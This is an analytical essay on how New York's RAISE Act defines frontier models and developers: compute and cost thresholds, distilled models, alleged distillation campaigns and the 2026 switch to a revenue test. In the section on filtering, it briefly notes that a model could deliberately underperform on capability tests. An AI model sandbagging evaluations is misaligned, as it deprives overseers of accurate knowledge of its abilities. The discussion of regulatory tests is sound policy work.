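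Mowshowitz, reading the B print in June 2025, reported an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro that there were probably no distilled models above $5 million yet, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. This was a language model's guess about unpublished costs. It also predicted that most distilled models above $5 million would come from the labs that made the largest models. The other distillers in its forecast would not have become large developers just by passing that threshold.

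Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued about the floor. One considered it very important and imagined a hedge fund that had trained $100 million worth of specialised models, at least one of which cost $5 million. If an intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the commenter feared that, without the floor, the whole fund would come under the act. The discussion was confused partly because some commenters were quoting the A print and others the B print.

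The fund would have been exempt under either. The A print's two spending conditions, $5 million on one model and $100 million in total, counted only spending on *frontier models*. The specialised models were not frontier models unless one of them passed both of paragraph (a)'s tests, which would have made the fund a large developer anyway. So the fund spent a couple of hundred dollars on frontier models, or possibly nothing, since Epoch AI's preliminary estimate put Behemoth at only about half the compute threshold.

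### Other ways to close the gap

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that developers could avoid a compute threshold in two ways. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only a student model distilled from it. Or it could start with a teacher below the threshold and use distillation to match the abilities of a model that would have crossed it. They propose that laws cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, however little compute the student took. They also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. With a tenfold saving, a threshold of 10^26 operations would become 10^25.

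New York's clause was close to the first proposal, but added a cost floor of $5 million. A rule based only on the teacher would cover even small hobby projects, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for many more developers to take it up (a team of six made Orca). If the teacher cost just over $100 million, the clause covered students up to 20 times cheaper. A student with the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos give would cost about $10 million and be a frontier model, while one with MiniMA's fiftyfold saving would cost about $2 million and not be covered.

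The distillation clause also covered models distilled from an unreleased frontier model, provided the distilled model's compute cost exceeded the clause's minimum. A lab that had trained the larger model was already a large developer, whether or not it released that model. But the clause did not cover models distilled from ones below the frontier threshold.

Lowering the threshold for distilled models would help when the teacher falls below it, though a tenfold cut is probably too large. A student that belongs above the threshold has to surpass such a teacher, which saves less compute than matching it. For reincarnation, the paper gives savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model but only two to five times for surpassing it. Those figures would put the adjusted threshold between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning and may not carry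 over to language models. A regulator would also have to find out that a developer had used distillation.

A law could instead add the teacher's training operations to the student's, as the European Commission's draft guidance does. In the opening example, the student's total would be about 1.26 × 10^26. The total can also exceed 10^26 when the teacher alone falls just below it. For example, if the teacher took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train and the student took 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.02 × 10^26. Adding only the operations the teacher uses to write examples would make little difference, because in the opening example they equal about 3 percent of the student's training operations.

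New York's definition of compute cost left out the cost of the teacher model. Had it been included, a firm that spent $6 million distilling another company's $120 million model would have had a compute cost of at least $126 million and become a large developer. Including the teacher's cost makes sense if the aim is to cover dangerous models, but less sense if the aim is to put duties on companies that can afford them, because the firm never had the $120 million.

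### DeepSeek and the allegations of distillation

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became the best-known example of cheap training when it put the cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. That is just above the act's cost floor for distilled models, and V3 would have fallen below it if average prices had been 11 percent lower. But on the known facts, V3 would not have been a frontier model even if DeepSeek had distilled it from American models.

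DeepSeek's V3 could not have qualified under paragraph (a). At $36 million for 10^26 operations, the lowest price calculated earlier, its $5.6 million training cost would buy only 1.6 × 10^25. Paragraph (b) required a teacher model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model was publicly known when V3 came out in December 2024. DeepSeek would also have needed 18 distilled models at $5.6 million each to become a large developer.

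In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Computer Weekly reported. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further that September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI found related activity across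 more than 15,000 users and attributed a central group to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, and China has rejected the wider claims.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own traffic, so they are well placed to tell when somebody has collected answers on a large scale. They have a harder time knowing what the collector then trained and how much the answers contributed. The most recent claims are that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data, and that similar outputs alone don't prove that one model learned from another.

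The agencies list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before xAI released Grok 4 that July and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so those two models could only have contributed to later versions.

The clause did not say whether a model trained only partly on a larger model's outputs counted as distilled. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.16 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Such a small share could still be valuable, because a developer can choose prompts that draw out the skills it wants. But a company could argue that a model with 99.84 percent of its data from elsewhere was not a distilled model.

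The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The RAISE Act's measure of compute cost would have left it out too. If the agencies are right that this omission hides most of such a model's value, the act's $5 million floor for distilled models was based on the wrong measure.

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2026. This is closer to the kind of case the clause was written for. Kimi K3 would have met the 2025 definition if Fable 5 passed both of paragraph (a)'s tests and K3 was smaller, similarly capable and above the floor. Moonshot would still have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on such models. Eden points out that even then, the act had no mechanism for enforcing those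 duties against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States.

### Distilled models under the 2026 text

New York repealed the distillation clause in March 2026, before most of these allegations, and kept only the compute threshold for models. In the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the companion to the bill that Hochul signed, the compute total includes changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Whether a distilled model counts as a frontier model therefore depends on how its developer makes it.

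| How the developer makes the student | Operations that count | Frontier model under the 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model with 6 × 10^24 operations, partly on the teacher's answers | The student's own | No |
| Fine-tunes a different model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, on the teacher's answers | That model's original run and the fine-tuning | No, unless the fine-tuning is enormous |
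| Removes weights from a teacher trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and retrains what is left | The teacher's original run and the retraining | Probably |

The last row assumes that cutting down a model is a "material modification", which seems the natural reading. A lab could avoid that result by training a new student on the same teacher's answers, even if the two students were equally capable.

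A company that makes only distilled models below the compute threshold has no duties under the 2026 text, whatever its revenue. A large frontier developer must still have a safety framework for its frontier models, but the framework does not have to cover its smaller distilled models. It is also harder now to argue that a lab enabled the harm by using the teacher model, because a catastrophic risk must come from something a frontier model itself does, and the distilled model is not a frontier model.

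The amendment also narrowed what developers must report about attempts to distil their models. The 2025 text included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among its safety incidents, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A campaign with 24,000 fraudulent accounts might have met that description, in which case the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state. The 2026 list omits unauthorized use. It covers access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and distillation through a chatbot doesn't require the weights.

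From January 2028, the state office that administers the law must send the governor and legislature a yearly report, which can include recommended changes to the act. The office could use these reports to ask for a new distillation rule.

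## Do compute and cost tests pick out the models that pose the risks?

New York's legislators wanted to find models that could help someone kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars of damage, and they used training compute as a stand-in for that danger. More training compute usually lowers a model's error in predicting text, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Lower error usually comes with greater ability, which makes a model more dangerous if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. Even defenders of compute thresholds accept that these links are loose. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute a crude proxy for ability and an "even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

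### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly, but the model has to exist first. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and no test can prove that an ability is absent. A developer could also choose easy tests, or a model could deliberately underperform. Estimating risk directly requires a history of accidents, which nobody has. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until after release.

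Compute avoids most of these problems. A developer can calculate it before training, and a cloud company can check the figure against the chip-hours it bills. Using less compute to escape the law generally makes the model worse. Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent support.

Both papers propose using compute only to select models for closer study, and using tests of the models' abilities to determine what precautions they need. New York's law fits that design fairly well. The 2025 version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but did not ban models for their size alone. Under the 2026 text, published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, assess its models against them and describe its precautions.

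But a model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage. The European Union's AI Act has a remedy for this, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe in *Beyond FLOPs*. The European Commission can designate a model below the Act's compute threshold if the model has high-impact abilities. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. New York's definition of a frontier model has neither exception.

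Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group, compares one to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which nobody can show to be better than 66. The comparison fits the choice of number but not its effect over time, because 10^26 operations produce a more capable model as training methods improve, while driving at 65 miles an hour stays about as dangerous.

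### Hooker's objection and the evidence since

The main argument against compute thresholds is that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds then in force "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that better data, training methods and model designs were letting small models outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion weights rose from an average of 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years.

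These comparisons measure models by their number of weights rather than by the operations used to train them, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. They also compare new small models with older large ones. Hooker says no model in use in mid-2024 had reached 10^26 operations, so her evidence could not show that models below that threshold would rival models above it.

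A better example came a year later with GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less compute to train. A ranking by compute alone would have put the less capable model first. New designs may widen the gap between compute and capability. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind research model that performed about as well as standard designs after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, though this result may not carry over to the largest models. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described improving methods as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute.

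It is hard to give a single rate for this improvement, because the rate depends on which test defines the ability. Pistillo and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using "effective compute", a count adjusted for better methods as economists adjust prices for inflation. A range of assumed rates still indicates the scale. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

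| Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same ability | Time until 10^26 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| To two-thirds | About 4 years |
| To a half | About 2 years and 4 months |
| To a third | About 1 year and 6 months |

The RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after its introduction. At the fastest of these rates, an ability that now requires a model above the threshold could be available in a model below it in less time than that.

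### Ability gained after training

A developer can also improve a model's results by spending more computing each time it runs. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, look up documents, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem on 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successful one. That is easier for a cyberattack, where the attacker can run the code and see whether it works, than for a biological weapon, where checking takes laboratory work.

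Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Pistillo and colleagues put the upper end at 30. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would match an unimproved model trained at the compute threshold. But the range of 5 to 20 comes from 2023 work, before companies sold models trained to reason at length, so it is a poor guide to how much those models gain from such improvements.

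Developers improve their largest models in the same ways as their smaller ones, so the models with the most training compute may remain the most capable. Weil and colleagues argued in April 2025 that, for any fixed amount of computing at run time, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. This supports using training compute to identify the leading models. It gives less support to a fixed legal threshold, because a model that can guide someone through making a weapon is dangerous even if a larger one could do it better. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. New York left no such margin, and its threshold is ten times the EU's.

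Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the larger cases they knew of. Epoch AI has since allowed for up to 30 percent in OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models. New York's 2026 text counts these later stages, which now looks like the better choice.

### Specialised and open models

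Compute thresholds fit the danger least well in biology. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. President Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six. Its training compute was still less than a hundredth of New York's threshold. The 2026 text would exclude such a narrow tool anyway, because a frontier model must be designed for general use.

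Hooker saw no clear sign that biology models near or above the low threshold of 10^23 operations were more dangerous than earlier ones. She also pointed out that a developer could avoid the biological category by keeping sequence data below half of the training set.

Anyone can download a model with open weights and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open-weight models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties.

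How far open models trail the leading ones determines how soon a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. As a rough guide from an older case, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used at least about as much training compute as GPT-4, about 16 months after GPT-4. Both were well below 10^26 operations. The lag in ability can be shorter than the lag in compute, because later developers have better methods and can distil from existing models.

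It is hard to check whether today's best open models fall below the threshold, because several developers publish too little information. To find models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for any that scored as well as models already known to have passed that level, then estimated their compute. This is a sensible way to build a list, but any compute estimates based on test scores cannot also be evidence that compute predicts ability.

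### How many models will cross the line

A threshold is useful as a filter only while it excludes most models. In a widely repeated forecast published on 30 May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run. They then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models would pass each threshold.

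| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median scenario extends past trends, including 4.6-fold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training run. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. Even then, the number of models grows about sixfold in three years.

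The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. Leaving out the rest matters more as the leading models move further above a threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, but considered only 156 of them notable. It thought the full number of published models at that level could easily be four times its projections. If the same were true of 10^26 in 2030, the median forecast would imply more than 900 models above that threshold.

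Epoch AI counts each main training run once. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 was made by training V3 further. New York requires a new transparency report for any "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so one run could lead to several reports. But the state's workload depends partly on how many companies it supervises, and a few companies may train most of the models.

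These numbers look less alarming for a law that mainly requires published documents than for one that requires a licence. The harder problem is that the threshold would no longer single out the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. With Grok 4 as the 2025 baseline, that is 5 × 10^29 operations, or 5,000 times New York's threshold.

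### Why the two tests age differently

Two trends affect the thresholds. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, while cheaper computing reduces the price of each operation. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing does not make a model of a given size more dangerous, but it lets more companies afford one. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more developers as prices fall. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare smaller developers, but they would be accepting more risk.

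New York's cost test automatically raised the number of operations needed for coverage as computing prices fell. Pistillo and colleagues recommend considering a cost condition for this reason, and give SB 1047 as an example.

The drawback of this adjustment is that models with a given ability fall outside the law sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with a dangerous ability initially takes 5 × 10^26 operations, at one dollar per 10^18 operations. Suppose also that each year better methods halve the operations needed and the price of computing falls by 20 percent.

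| Year | Operations needed | Compute cost | Covered by the compute line alone? | Covered by both tests together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $200 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^26 | $80 million | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^25 | $32 million | No | No |

The cost test stops covering new models with this ability only a year before the compute test does. Most of this loss of coverage comes from better methods, which weaken both tests. If methods did not improve, the compute test would cover such models indefinitely, and the cost test would do so for eight years. If prices rose, as chip rental prices did in 2026, the cost test would cover them for longer.

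The cost test would not have kept the law focused on the leading models for long either. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6 times a year and spending on its chips about three times. The difference, a factor of about 1.5 a year, comes from cheaper computing and longer runs. Even if falling prices accounted for all of it, the cost test's effective threshold would rise only about eightfold in five years, from 10^26 to roughly 8 × 10^26 operations, while the compute of the largest models would grow a thousandfold. The test would have excluded some smaller models, but the threshold would still have been hundreds of times below the compute of the largest ones.

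### Who can change the numbers

Any fixed compute or cost threshold will need to change, and Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The laws differ in who may change the threshold.

| Law | Who reviews the threshold | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Nobody | Nothing; the legislature would have to act unprompted |
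| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | The state's AI office, every year from 2028 | Recommend changes to the governor and legislature |
| California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology, by 1 January 2027 | Assess whether the definition of a frontier model is still accurate |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Change the threshold itself |

Weil and colleagues wrote that the final draft of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. That seems wrong, since the bill let the state change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

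California's assessment is due on the day New York's law takes effect, a year before New York's first report. SB 53 also states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Anthropic, when it endorsed the bill, called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

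New York's 2026 text also has a section on rulemaking, but an agency ordinarily cannot change a number in a statute by regulation. Weil and colleagues list three common worries about giving agencies that power: that sudden changes would disrupt companies' plans, that an agency would stretch the law to cover ordinary software, and that it would lack expertise. They suggest fixed review dates, proper staffing and a clause stating which models the law is meant to reach.

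A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid some of these worries. Heim and Koessler mention one that stays at a tenth of the largest model's training compute, and Hooker proposes one set at a percentile of the models released each year, combined with several measures of performance. Both would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer could not be sure before training where its model would rank, because that depends on what its rivals release. A rising threshold would also stop covering models with older abilities even faster than New York's cost test would. If the largest model used 5 × 10^29 operations, a threshold at a tenth of that would exempt every model that exists today.

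Whoever reviews New York's compute threshold will need to know how much compute developers use, but the transparency reports do not have to include it. They cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, with summaries of risk assessments from the largest companies. The office decides what large frontier developers must put in their registration statements, so it could try asking for the figure there. It would still get no information from developers just below the threshold, whose models would be the best evidence that the threshold is too high.

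## Why did New York replace the cost test with a revenue test?

New York dropped the cost test because Governor Hochul wanted the RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53, which sorts companies by revenue. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, more than three months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so Hochul had a finished statute to copy from when she took up the bill in December.

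### The December bargain

On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Two people who had seen the draft said it replaced the bill's text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The test for companies went from $100 million of compute cost to $500 million of revenue, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

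Legislators understood this to be Hochul's final offer. Sources told City & State that a veto was likely unless she changed her position, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, had wanted to go further than that law. But the two sides settled within ten days, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December in return for a promise of amendments.

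| | Bill as passed | Hochul's draft | Final bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for companies | $100 million of compute cost | $500 million of revenue | $500 million of revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No rule | No rule |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for either | $1 million and $3 million |

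City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes some smaller changes that the sponsors also won. Companies must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. Their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires companies to describe only how they approach them. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also lists the new state office and the fees that pay for it.

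These gains all concern what a covered company must do. The thresholds in Hochul's draft went through unchanged. Bores still counted the result as a success because it showed that a state could go beyond SB 53.

### Hochul's reasons

Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the passage that follows, in which she lists the changes she had agreed with the legislature, including published frameworks with standardised criteria and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. She mentions neither cost nor revenue in that passage. Her press release, as quoted in the article, also describes only the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

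The phrase about specificity more likely refers to the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" than to the cost test. Technology lobbyists had been telling Hochul that this wording was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). A developer applying the cost test did have to choose among several possible averages of cloud prices, but the changes that she listed do not concern prices, and the bill already gave specific thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

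Companies did press Hochul to follow California. Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups wanted the bill to mirror SB 53 more closely. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her draft removed key provisions that the industry opposed. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, publicly argued for copying SB 53. She said that every major technology company is in New York, California or both, so matching laws in the two states would amount to a national standard. But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language.

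Campaign money is a more speculative explanation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores and his bill in the same week as the draft. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. Her spokesperson replied that donations have no effect on government decisions. The source's reaction is weak evidence, and Bores had himself held an event that raised $250,000 for Hochul.

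None of these accounts describes a company asking specifically for the revenue test. Lobbying may explain why Hochul turned to SB 53, but she probably accepted the revenue test as part of a text she wanted for other reasons.

President Trump signed the federal executive order on state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her draft, so the signed order cannot have prompted the draft. But he had announced it beforehand, and WRVO reported that Hochul acknowledged it was now part of her decision. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Trump's stated objection was to a patchwork of state rules, and those rules vary less when two states have nearly the same law.

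That would have been a reason to adopt California's text, whatever test it contained. But adopting that text offered limited protection, since Davis Wright Tremaine still considered both states' laws prime targets for a federal challenge in April 2026.

### The signed text and the amendment

Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 as S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. Its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer match word for word those in SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, except for cross-references.

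| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | A foundation model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Stages of training that count towards it | No rule | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Cost of the model | More than $100 million for the final training run | No test |
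| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No rule |
| When a newcomer is first covered | After training a frontier model | On starting to train one |
| Test for the fullest duties | More than $100 million of compute cost on frontier models | More than $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |

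Because later training now counts, a model can cross the compute threshold after its release, a possibility Cooley points out to developers. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^24 more on reinforcement learning every three months. After six months the total is exactly 10^26, but the law requires more than that. After nine months it is 1.02 × 10^26, and the company is a frontier developer. Under the signed text, the same company could have argued that the later training did not count, and a model this close to the threshold might not have met the cost test anyway.

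The amendment also removed the rule on buyers, a change that has had less attention. Under the signed text, a bank that bought all rights in a $150 million frontier model would have become the large developer. A frontier developer is now someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The bank has done neither, so it has no duties, whatever its revenue. In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the only effect of a transfer of ownership is that a large frontier developer must renew its filing with the state.

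Buying the whole company has the opposite result because the amended text counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a bank with $50 billion of revenue buys control of a lab with $50 million, the lab becomes a large frontier developer, apparently at once. Under the signed text, a purchase of shares changed nothing because the same company still owned the model.

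### Eight days in March

The signed act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which is 19 March 2026 if 20 December counts as the first day. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had eight days to sign it before the cost test took effect, but she did not sign until 27 March.

Section 3 of the amendment replaces the ninetieth day with 1 January 2027. Under section 5, that change took effect immediately, on 27 March, and neither section makes it retroactive to 19 March. Courts generally do not apply a statute retroactively unless the legislature has made clear that they should. The cost test was therefore formally in force from 19 to 26 March 2026.

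A court might still read the new date as if it had been there from the start, because the legislature plainly never meant the first version to operate. But the wording offers little support for that reading, and the legislature could easily have backdated section 3.

The late signature also made it unclear when the new article takes effect. Section 5 makes the repeal of the old article and the start of the new one take effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the 2025 act. The better reading is that the new date in section 3 governs both, so the old article stopped applying on 27 March and will be repealed on 1 January 2027, when it would otherwise have resumed. Lawyers and the state treat 1 January 2027 as the start date. Someone could still argue that the 2025 act had already taken effect on 19 March, so the new article applied as soon as Hochul signed it.

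Commentary from December 2025 differs on this point because some lawyers described the version of the act that was signed and others described the version that was promised. Berman and Oberfield expected it to be enforceable in the spring. The National Law Review gave the date as 1 January 2027, but made clear that the statute as enacted still used compute cost. The difference would have mattered to a company only if it released a frontier model without a safety protocol in those eight days. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over any such release.

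### The two tiers

The signed act placed all of its duties on large developers and none on other companies. The amendment copies California's two tiers of covered companies, both of which start at the compute threshold.

The lower tier covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, as well as the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company that already publishes a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, can include this information there. None of this information requires testing the model for danger. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives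 are at imminent risk. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers have those duties and several more. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. They must also register and pay fees, and a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

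The civil penalties apply only to this upper tier. Section 1427 allows the attorney general to seek them only where "a large frontier developer" has failed to comply, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the provisions for all frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under section 1427. It could still face an ordinary fraud or consumer protection case over a misleading public statement, because the act leaves other laws in place. Private individuals cannot sue under the act.

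The fines are small relative to company revenue. Only companies with more than $500 million of revenue in the preceding year can be fined, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue and a $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent.

The two tiers separate big and small companies. Every model that the act covers took more than 10^26 operations to train, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the incident reports as covering "both big and small models".

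### Who gained and who lost

A new lab with investor funding and $5 million of revenue might spend $300 million on one final training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the signed text, it would have been a large developer, subject to every duty and to fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Under the amended text, it would be a frontier developer in the lower tier, which must publish a short report but faces no civil penalties under section 1427.

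The lab can move into the upper tier only after a delay, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If it earns $50 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028, it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2029. The model that generated the revenue could be two years old by then. A lab can also move down if its revenue falls below $500 million, even while people still use its models. Under the signed text, a company that had trained a $300 million model remained a large developer permanently.

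A technology company with $20 billion of revenue might train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. At that price, about 73 cents per 10^18 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost threshold. The company would therefore have had no duties under the signed text, but the amended text places it in the upper tier. The example is realistic, since 10^26 operations in 8-bit cost about $82 million on H100 chips at their one-year contract price in March 2026.

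The table adds some variations. All of the companies have a connection with New York.

| Case | Signed text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with $5 million of revenue trains one $300 million model | All duties | Lower tier, no civil penalties |
| Same lab, controlled by a company with $2 billion of revenue | All duties | Upper tier |
| Same lab spends the $300 million on six models of 5 × 10^25 operations each | No duties | No duties |
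| Company with $20 billion of revenue trains a 1.1 × 10^26 model for $80 million | No duties | Upper tier |
| Company with $200 million of revenue trains the same $80 million model | No duties | Lower tier |
| Company distils 20 models from another company's frontier model, at $6 million each | All duties | No duties |
| Bank buys all rights in the $300 million model | All duties | No duties |

In the second case, the parent company's revenue counts because the parent controls the lab. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so a start-up does not enter the upper tier just because a very large company invested in it.

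Morrison Foerster describes the amendment as narrowing the group of companies with additional obligations. That is true for labs with investors but few customers, but the amendment also widened the law to include large companies that train models cheaply, a group that should grow as chips become more efficient. MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers. The amended law still covers a lab that has trained a model at that level but has yet to sell anything, though only the lower tier's duties apply.

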